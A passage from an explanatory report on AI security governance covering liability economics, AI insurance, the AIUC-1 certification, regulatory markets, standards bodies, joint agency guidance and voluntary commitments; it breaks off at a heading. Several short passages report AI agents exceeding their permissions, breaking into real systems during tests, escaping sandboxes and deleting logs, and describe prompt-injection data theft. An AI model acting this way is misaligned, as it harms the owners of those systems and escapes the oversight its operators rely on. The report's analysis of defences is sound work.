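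Liability can correct this even if victims recover only part of their losses. If they recover a share *s* of their $18 million on average, the firm's expected saving becomes 0.1 × (2 + 18*s*) million dollars, which reaches the control's $0.5 million cost when *s* is one sixth. The control therefore pays for itself once courts make the firm pay $3 million of the $18 million. But victims may not recover even a sixth when they cannot identify the attacker, as Hugging Face could not at first, or when each of them loses too little to hire a lawyer.

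The repair also fails if the firm has too little money. A firm with $4 million in assets can lose no more than $4 million, however many people it harms. The control therefore saves it at most $0.4 million, and the firm still won't buy the control. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout notes that large companies can be judgment-proof too, if the catastrophe is big enough.

Compulsory insurance could close that gap. If the firm has to carry cover for the full $20 million, including the harm to others, its fair premium falls by $2 million when it adopts the control, so it will spend the $0.5 million to get the reduction. But an insurer can only lower the premium for a control it can observe. If it can't tell whether the control is there, the firm pays the same premium either way and no longer bears even its own $2 million loss. The firm then has less reason to take care than it had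 without insurance, which economists call moral hazard.

### Strong filters, weak filters and the price of not knowing

Even a buyer that would bear the whole loss needs to know what it is buying. Suppose a strong filter is worth 200 to a buyer and costs 140 to supply, while a weak one is worth 50 and costs 20. If buyers could tell them apart, suppliers could sell both at a profit. Each strong filter would create a gain of 60 for buyer and seller to share, twice the 30 from a weak one.

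Suppose buyers can't tell strong filters from weak ones and expect equal numbers of each. An average filter is worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 = 125 to them, so nobody offers more than that. Suppliers of strong filters can't cover their costs of 140, so they leave the market or lower their quality. Once buyers realise that only weak filters remain, they will pay at most 50. Buyers would have paid enough to cover the cost of strong filters, but honest suppliers couldn't prove that theirs were strong.

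The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example, and the security engineer Ross Anderson applied the reasoning to computer security in 2001. The problem may be worse in security. The buyer of a bad car discovers its faults by driving it, but a company can own a weak filter for years without learning that it is weak, because a year without incidents may mean either that the filter worked or that nobody attacked.

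The market need not collapse. If buyers believe that at least 60 per cent of filters are strong, an average filter is worth 140 or more to them, and the strong suppliers can stay. A certificate can create that belief even if the test behind it is fairly poor. Suppose that all the strong filters pass and two thirds of the weak ones do too. Strong filters then make up 60 per cent of certified filters, which is just enough, ignoring the cost of the test.

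But such a certificate would let the maker of a weak filter charge 140 for a product that costs 20 to supply. That maker would pay a lot for a lenient examiner, so the certificate keeps its value only if the examiner can reject products from the companies that pay it without endangering its own business.

### AI insurance in late 2026

Insurers have recently put much of their effort into deciding which AI losses to cover, a different task from telling customers how to prevent them.

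The best-known change came from the Insurance Services Office (not the standards body ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes the standard forms on which most American general liability policies build. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and completed work. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes about how far the exclusions reach, because they apply to anything "arising out of" generative AI and define it broadly enough to include models that write text or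 code.

It is hard to tell how many policies now contain these exclusions. According to Hinton's account of the RAND study, the office's forms appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these particular ones. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Some insurers have written their own, including Berkley, which filed an exclusion for some specialist policies that extends even to a company's staff training on AI and its public statements about it.

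Many customers may not have noticed the AI exclusions in their policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned brokers in November that most of their clients had not checked their cover. A month earlier, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

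For AI security, cyber policies matter more than general liability policies, and cyber insurers have been less inclined to withdraw coverage. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, although some were discussing narrower exclusions. For example, QBE still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

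Most cyber policies pay out only after a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, so they may not cover losses caused by AI agents. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to repair vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a loss, but there was no conventional hacker, and the agent may have used only the access the company gave it. In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms to cover agent losses that fall outside standard policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

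The largest group of insurers in the RAND study has neither included nor excluded AI in its policies, which the trade calls "silent". A customer with a silent policy may well get paid, but only after an argument about wording written before agents existed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC and co-authors including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in conventional policies not designed for them. AIUC sells the alternative, so it gains if insurers find the figure alarming. Still, silent policies weaken the case for markets, because an insurer that hasn't priced a risk can't offer a discount to a customer who reduces it.

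*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed map of what insurers say they cover. The researchers compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a visible position in 461 of the 1,430 pairings. Of those 461, the insurer claimed to cover the threat in 52.7 per cent, the policy was silent in 27.5 per cent, and it excluded the threat in 19.7 per cent. The researchers accepted marketing claims as stated, so they treat the share of claimed cover as an upper bound. These percentages do not predict whether an insurer would pay a particular claim.

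One of the gaps they found concerns agents that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages outside the company. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from such an agent, but removing any one of the three abilities prevents this. An insurer could inspect an agent's set-up and charge less when the customer has removed one, which is the kind of pressure markets are supposed to create. No public insurance product appeared to be priced directly on this basis.

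Insurers lack the data for much of this. They have few AI claims from which to calculate a price, and their existing cyber practices may not work for AI. Erin Kenneally says in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in that figure. But if the figure is even roughly right, insurers can't just reuse their cyber questionnaires.

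The other difficulty is that many losses could arrive together. Insurance depends on most customers not suffering a disaster at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to *The coverage gap*. But they can't price the failure of one widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers in this way.

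Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worry will pass. They predict that AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny business to a thriving one. They put the cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion in the United States alone, which is hard to reconcile with Munich Re's estimate of nearly $15 billion worldwide, but the market is large by either estimate.

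*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more guarded. Its abstract warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability. It argues that cover in the billions is possible by 2030 only if the industry coordinates on matters such as incident data and standards. This is awkward for the case for markets, which began from the idea that no coordinating body would be needed. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also proposes four policy interventions to help the market develop.

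### AIUC-1, a standard with a policy attached

The fullest attempt to combine these channels is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls on subjects such as security, reliability and data privacy. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires technical limits that stop an agent from using its tools beyond their intended scope, and it requires outside experts to test those tools at least every three months.

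A vendor chooses an agent to certify. An auditor approved by AIUC examines the vendor's policies and controls, while AIUC attacks the agent in technical tests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises this audit as one of BSI's services. If the agent passes, AIUC issues a certificate, repeats the tests every quarter and requires a new audit each year. With the certificate, the vendor can also seek insurance. Leung and colleagues list AIUC's agent cover at $50 million, tied to the AIUC-1 audit.

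ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy this way. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other adversarial tests, and that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. A buyer who knows nothing about prompt injection can at least see that someone tested for it and that an insurer was willing to cover the agents.

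But AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings preceded the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason not to certify agents too easily, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certified.

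That reply is good in principle, and AIUC does have an incentive that an ordinary certifier lacks. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, so a buyer would learn a lot from knowing that share. Leung and colleagues describe the company as a managing general agent, a firm that writes policies backed by other insurers' money. Such firms typically earn commission while the backers pay most of the claims. AIUC would still suffer if its certified agents kept failing, since its backers could withdraw, but that threat is a slower and weaker incentive than paying the claims itself.

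AIUC-1 also does not define an AI agent, so each vendor can choose what to submit for certification. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit examined, because a certificate for "the agent" may not cover the configuration they will use. The scheme is aimed at agents that vendors sell, so it would probably not have applied to the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

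### When insurers reduce harm

Trout's paper tries to explain why insurers sometimes make an industry safer and sometimes don't. Trout now works at AIUC but reports finishing the research before joining and taking no money from the company for it (*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, 2026).

The paper's test has two parts. First, an insurer must be well placed to correct some distortion, such as firms that could never pay for the damage they cause, or founders who are too optimistic. Second, the insurer's efforts to prevent losses must outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates. To prevent losses, it can leave part of the loss with the customer, price each customer separately, monitor behaviour, insist on a safety code, refuse claims after gross negligence, pay for safety research, and lobby for stricter laws.

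Trout concludes that insurers can help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because ordinary market pressure is weakest there. One of the paper's examples is an AI model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's models did something similar about seven months later, but without causing the losses of more than $100 million that Trout's category requires.

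Some evidence suggests that the idea can work. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs that judgment-proof firms take too little care, and cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve the outcome. But an oil well is easier to inspect than an AI system, and its dangers don't change every few months.

Insurers have also at times underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. And a company can insure against its own carelessness but not against harm it inflicts deliberately. An insurer might therefore press a developer to guard its weights better, but it has no leverage over someone trying to steal them.

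Cyber insurance should be the best guide to how insurance would affect AI security, but scholars interpret it differently. Leung and colleagues cite Shauhin Talesh's work on how cyber insurers act as de facto regulators by turning contested risks into underwriting standards. Trout cites *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, as an example of insurers helping customers use lawyers to avoid liability. Schwarcz and Wolff have since drawn on lessons from cybersecurity to write about the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

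An underwriting standard shows only that insurers ask for something. Testing whether their demands improve security would require comparing breaches at insured firms with breaches at similar uninsured firms, or following the same firms as their insurers' demands changed. The growth that Abraham and Sharkey point to doesn't show whether security improved, because an insurer can prosper by spreading losses without preventing any.

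Trout doesn't expect the market alone to produce the right insurance arrangement for the largest AI developers. The paper recommends a law requiring them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A shared insurer would see all of their incidents and could fund research that no single developer would pay for. The law would also bar a developer from relying on a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns. Econofact reports that some AI companies, after failing to buy enough cover, have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. A developer that does so keeps its incentive to avoid its own losses, but no outside insurer inspects it.

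Trout's proposal may well be sensible, but it gives up much of what made markets attractive. With a single insurer, nobody can compare different insurers' demands, and a government has to create the market by law.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, try to keep the competition while accepting that the state must be involved. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who then listed OpenAI among her affiliations, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who answered Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Under their plan, a government would decide what outcome it wants and leave the method to private regulators. For agents that handle money, for example, it might set a maximum rate of fraudulent payments. The system would then work like this:

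1. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
2. The law requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
3. The regulators compete for these customers by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the same outcome.
4. The government supervises the regulators and sets the rules for their competition.

A private regulator could write rules, carry out inspections, punish violations and invent new tools. Hadfield and Clark imagine one that requires a bank to let the regulator's software sample transactions and audit the bank's AI automatically. Private regulators could seek licences in several countries, which might spread common practices without a treaty.

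In principle, the plan addresses both failures in the worked examples. A company could no longer skip a control that mostly benefits others, and buyers could learn something about the quality of an inspection from the inspector's licence. Hadfield and Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, have since developed a version with "independent verification organisations", whose licences a government could revoke if their methods became obsolete or they lost their independence. They argue that private insurance also needs this public framework, since insurers can't price AI risk until the law establishes who is liable.

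The obvious objection is that AI companies would seek out the most lenient regulator, as companies once did with credit rating agencies. The threat of losing its licence is meant to keep a regulator from being lenient, but the government would have to notice the leniency first. Counting incidents would work for fraudulent payments but mostly not for stolen model weights, because a regulator whose clients have suffered no thefts in three years may be excellent or merely lucky. Officials would then have to judge the regulator's methods, but the government would have hired private regulators because its officials lacked much of the technical knowledge needed to do that.

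Competition may also be limited where the danger is greatest, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A private regulator that lost one of them as a customer could therefore lose a large part of its income. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances.

A bill in Ohio could also weaken the incentive that liability creates. Courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it submitted to verification by a licensed organisation. This would give developers a strong reason to take part. Victims could still rebut the presumption, but much of the evidence they needed would be in the developer's own records. In the earlier example, the firm bought the control only if victims could expect to recover at least a sixth of their losses. If the presumption pushed expected recoveries below that level, the firm would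 have no financial reason to buy the control unless its verifier required it.

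## The case for governments acting together

Compulsory insurance, licensed private regulators and liability rules all need government backing, but a government's powers mostly stop at its border, and attacks on AI systems can cross it. A thief who copies an American developer's weights can run them in any country with enough chips. Kimi K3 doesn't even have to be stolen, because anyone can download it. On 22 June 2026, officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the latest AI was about to make hackers far more capable, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026).

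Governments would have a reason to coordinate even if each cared only about its own citizens. Suppose a security rule costs a country's companies 3 and prevents damage worth 2 at home and another 2 in a neighbouring country. A country that adopts the rule alone loses 1. If both adopt it, each avoids damage worth 4 and gains 1. But a country would gain 2 if its neighbour adopted the rule and it did not, so an agreement needs something to discourage members from dropping out.

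Security advice is also a public good. A guide to securing agents is expensive to write but cheap to copy, and one company can use it without making it less useful to others. Private authors can't charge most of the people who benefit, so they tend to write too little or give the advice away to sell something else. Several governments can split the cost and pool their experts.

Public agencies don't sell AI products, so they can advise against buying one. In this year's advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies tell organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value, which few companies that sell agents would suggest.

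The last argument is that joint action reduces duplication. A supplier with customers in ten countries would rather meet one set of requirements than ten, and Europe has a procedure for aligning national standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the full text of EN 304 223, gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

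Governments have four main ways of cooperating on AI security, and these advantages don't apply equally to all of them.

| Route | Who drafts | Who approves | Time taken | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint agency guidance | Staff of national cyber agencies | Each agency that signs | Weeks, at the quickest | None |
| Formal standards | Expert committees that include company staff | National standards bodies, by vote | About two to four years | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
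| EU law backed by a standard | The European Commission proposes the law; a standards committee writes the detail | Parliament and member governments pass the law; national standards bodies approve the standard | More than five years so far | Fines for breaking the law |
| Intergovernmental bodies | Officials and invited experts | Member governments, usually by consensus | Months for a short code | Mostly political pressure |

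### Joint guidance from national agencies

In November 2023 the British NCSC and the American CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, endorsed by agencies from 18 countries, including their own. The document gave anyone building an AI system general advice on design, development, deployment and operation. Its largest effect has probably been as the starting point for EN 304 223.

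The 2026 advice on agents is more specific and has fewer signatories. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unwanted behaviour, failures that spread through connected agents, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause. Besides restricting an agent's access, they advise organisations to:

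- give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire quickly
- start with low-risk tasks and widen the agent's freedom in stages
- have people, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval
- keep agents from changing the logs that record what they did
- be able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions

The agencies illustrate their advice about logs with an invented case. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update everywhere and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the evidence. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

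This is sensible advice, and a company that followed all of it would be hard to attack through its agents. But the document contains more than 100 recommended practices and doesn't rank them, so a small company has to work out which ten to start with. It also refers readers to 31 further documents and web pages. The agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on their advice, and they admit that weak evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

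The common text has also started to split. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is a Canadian edition that came out on 21 July and changed again in September. Australia has published separate guidance on agent harnesses, announced in the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*.

Britain's NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, five weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. According to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice followed several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody approved. The NCSC told organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, to block network connections by default where possible, and to make sure they can halt an agent immediately. It also warned that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox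 meant to contain them, as had happened at OpenAI. The NCSC was able to move this quickly because it acted alone and said that formal guidance would later replace the advice.

### Standards from ETSI and ISO

Formal standards take longer because more people have to agree. An ETSI technical committee wrote EN 304 223, and ETSI (2025) published an earlier version, with 72 detailed provisions, as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards organisations then approved the European Standard by vote, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* describes. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, less than eight months after the specification and about two years after the agencies' guidelines.

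The resulting standard is more useful to a buyer than the agencies' guidance because it lists the parties mainly responsible for each principle. A hospital buying a diagnostic system can see which duties belong to the developer and which to itself, then write the standard into the contract.

ISO/IEC 27090, which is also finished, covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on what each one is, what it can cause, and how to detect and limit it. The website ISO27001security complains that the standard deals with deliberate attacks that worry an AI system's owner, and largely disregards accidents, insiders and harm to third parties. If that is right, the standard would have been little help in July, when the owner's models harmed somebody else. But the site accepts that the field is extremely hard to standardise, and says that ISO's best standards improve with each edition until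 they stabilise markets.

The public-good argument is weaker for standards than for agency guidance, because readers often have to pay for standards. ETSI's standard is free, but the 46-page draft of the ISO document, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), cost at least €71.68 before tax from a German seller, and the draft European standard described below costs from €149.80. A bank won't notice the expense, but it might lead a small software company to settle for a vendor's free guide.

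### The EU's security duty and its unfinished standard

Only the European Union has tried to make a shared AI security rule legally binding across many countries. Article 15(5) of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they work by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must guard against threats including data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

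The article is short and doesn't specify how much protection is enough. The Act leaves that to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Companies have an incentive to follow these standards because, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a system that conforms to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A company can ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that it complies.

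The standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), better known by its number, prEN 18282. It takes a company through these steps:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the assets that need protecting.
2. Identify the vulnerabilities and threats that are specific to AI.
3. Decide which of the resulting risks matter.
4. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack.
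5. Test the system, including by attacking it, against set acceptance criteria.
6. Document all of this.

That structure suits an inspector, who can ask for the evidence at every step. The draft has only about one page on threats against generative AI, including language models, roughly half as much as it has on data poisoning. Many companies now need the most help with generative AI.

Work on the draft began in October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a record from the German standards body DIN. The public could comment until 15 July 2026. The members of CEN and CENELEC are standards bodies from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, so countries outside the EU have a say in how companies will meet an EU law.

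The wider programme is badly late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. EN 304 223 is a European Standard on AI security, but it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so conforming to it gives a company no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

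The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Parliament approved in June 2026. It delayed most high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products until 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the stated reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. She objects mainly to overregulation, but the delay should also bother people who want strict rules. Because the standards committees were late, companies got 16 more months before they had to comply with rules already passed into law, and some of those companies have staff on the committees.

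The most capable general-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act, with its own security duty. The Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. To impose a fine over that incident, it would still have had to establish that the Act covers a research prototype. The Commission has not even requested a standard for these models. It refers developers to a code of practice, which doesn't bring the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

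### The OECD, the G7, the ITU and the safety institutes

The G7 took about five months to produce its 2023 code of conduct, which asks developers to invest in security, among other things. The OECD runs the accompanying reporting framework, known as the Hiroshima framework. Participating developers report on how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the reports so that outsiders can compare them. A reader could learn, for example, that one company restricts access to its model weights more tightly than another. But nobody inspects the companies, and participation is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline to submit a report.

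The ITU has a much wider membership, and on AI security it has so far mostly brought people together to talk. According to its 2025 report, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, participants at a workshop generally agreed that testing needs better international collaboration. At the same event, Dutch researchers complained of a lack of openly available tools for assessing the security of AI systems. Atlas Computing presented the most ambitious idea, a research concept for chips that enforce rules. Governments would agree on a rule and send it to the chips through a secure channel that no single country controlled. If that worked, it would solve much of the enforcement problem, but first somebody would have to build the chips and governments would have to agree on the rules.

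Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test models, and in November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. The network has no power over developers, but its members have run joint tests, including tests of agents. Joint testing may be more useful than a treaty, since countries that measure a risk in the same way can at least base their disagreements on the same data.

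The best objection to all of these efforts is that they lack force, though an international body can put pressure on countries without a treaty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on workshops held in 2022 to recommend that the United States open talks in the G7 about an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force. The task force sets standards against money laundering, has its members review one another, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries as riskier, which costs the countries money. In the earlier example, a penalty worth more than 1 would stop a country from leaving the work to its neighbour. For the idea to work, AI security would need a standard clear enough to grade countries against and businesses that would act on the grades, and it doesn't yet have either.

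### Too slow for AI?

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 started in 2022, as OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT or preparing to. ISO put the draft on sale in April 2025, a month before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4. By the time the finished standard appeared in October 2026, Kimi K3 had been out for about three months, and three American developers had admitted that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

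A committee that takes four years can't keep up with the pace of change in AI. The Five Eyes agencies themselves warn that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) likewise says that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

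Intergovernmental bodies are slow, but they can still set security practices that rarely change. Limiting an agent's permissions, keeping its logs out of its reach and planning for a break-in were good ideas before language models existed, and they will probably still be good ideas in 2030. These bodies are a bad choice for deciding which prompt injections a product should resist this quarter, since attackers can change their methods long before a vote. Slowness is therefore a strong objection to having them write detailed technical standards, but a much weaker one for baselines such as EN 304 223.

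The slow standards bodies are also trying to work faster, at some risk to quality. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed AI drafts, aiming to have the standards by the end of 2026. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, the two bodies can skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next edition, so the published standard could contain a flaw that somebody had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. A year later the Commission proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting in general and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

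### Who writes the drafts

Public agencies sell nothing, but this is much less true of the people who write standards. Employees of technology companies sit on the committees because they know the subject and their employers can spare them. Even the 2023 guidelines, an agency document, list Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among their contributors. Rob van der Veer, a co-editor of the EU's AI security standard, is the chief AI officer of Software Improvement Group, which sells software assessments.

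That doesn't make the standard bad, or van der Veer biased. A committee with no one from industry would probably write requirements that nobody could meet. But others must be able to see and correct the draft, and the formal route is better for this than a company's own framework or an alliance's proposal. National bodies comment and vote, and a competitor can object to a clause that favours one firm's product. CEN and CENELEC report that their AI committee has attracted the widest participation in European AI standardisation, including academics, small firms and campaign groups.

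Organisations that take part don't all have the same influence, however. A large company can pay someone to attend meetings for two years, while a charity may only be able to attend two meetings. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters more because CEN and CENELEC may skip their final vote. A small drafting group would worry outsiders less if they could see who was in it and who had asked for each change.

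### Rivalry between governments

The countries that most need to agree on AI security are also competing in AI. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and it was not a founding member of the institutes' network. It does belong to ISO and the ITU, where its experts can work on the same documents as Americans and Europeans. So far, though, wider groups have demanded less of their members. ISO's new document offers guidance, and the ITU's workshop produced calls for collaboration. The binding rules come from the EU, whose members had agreed decades earlier to make law together.

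Rivalry also affects what governments will ask of their own companies. Raposo notes that the language around the EU's delay included "protecting Europe's competitiveness". This is the problem in the worked example, where a country that bears the cost of a rule alone ends up at a disadvantage.

Allied governments also have trouble acting together. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, points out that the June warning came after the US State Department had put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model. A Canadian or British company that takes the agencies' advice and builds its defences on an American model has to consider that Washington may one day cut off its access, which the joint guidance could not prevent.

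### When the adviser is also a spy

Five of the six agencies behind the advice on agents are signals intelligence agencies or parts of one, and the sixth, CISA, has no spying role. The five include the NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate. Canada's cyber centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, and Britain's is part of GCHQ. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* identifies New Zealand's centre as part of the GCSB, its intelligence bureau.

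These agencies know very well how attackers work because they employ attackers themselves. They also have a conflict of interest, different from a vendor's but just as real. An agency that finds a flaw in a widely used AI system can tell the developer, which protects everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw against foreign targets. This conflict can also affect standards. In 2013, reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden said that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved as a standard. NIST later withdrew the generator.

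The advice on agents is harder to corrupt in this way. The generator depended on numbers whose origin outsiders couldn't check, whereas any competent engineer can judge whether an agent should have short-lived credentials. Almost everything in the document would also make hacking harder for the agencies themselves. The greater risk is that the agencies leave something out, such as a kind of attack that they know about and want to keep using. Outsiders can't check for such omissions, so the advice is still worth reading, but alongside guidance from OWASP or ETSI.

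### MOSAIC and the surplus of guidance

A single baseline can save companies trouble only if one emerges. In late 2026, an organisation looking for help could choose among the agencies' guidance and its national offshoots, EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090, a draft European standard, and frameworks from NIST, OWASP and several industry groups. Each exists for a reason, but a security manager has to compare documents that use the same words differently.

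On 21 April 2026 some of the organisations responsible met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). OWASP's AI Exchange, which publishes open advice on AI security, called the meeting, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, co-hosted it. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists the other founding participants as NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Members of the ITU attended the forum, but the ITU is not a founder.

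MOSAIC's members plan to tell one another what they are working on, agree on what words such as "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, and admit any mature initiative that wants to join, rather than write another framework. The first tangible product is a shared taxonomy that the OWASP AI Exchange introduced on an open platform called OpenCRE. It links the terms and controls in one standard to the equivalents in others, and a test version is already public. A company that has met a requirement in one document could use it to find the matching requirement in another and avoid doing the same work twice.

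The founders make a weaker case that fragmentation does harm than they do for their remedy. The SANS Institute asserts that conflicting definitions lead to incidents, and cites its own survey, in which 27 per cent of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. But skills gaps are a different problem from conflicting guidance, and SANS sells courses to fix them. It is still plausible that ten overlapping documents waste people's time, which is reason enough for a free taxonomy.

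MOSAIC's seven founders include one government agency and none of the bodies that issue Europe's standards, although van der Veer connects MOSAIC to the draft for the AI Act. MOSAIC can show a company where two documents overlap, but if they contradict each other, it has no authority to decide which one the company should follow. A regulator will go by whichever document its own law recognises.

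## Do companies keep voluntary security promises?

Most AI security practice is still not required by law, so much depends on whether companies keep their promises. The best evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies in 2025 on their promises to the American government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple in July 2024.

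The companies made eight commitments, four of which concern security. They promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and their own staff, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments cover labelling AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for social benefit. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no system to monitor progress.

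### How the 16 companies scored

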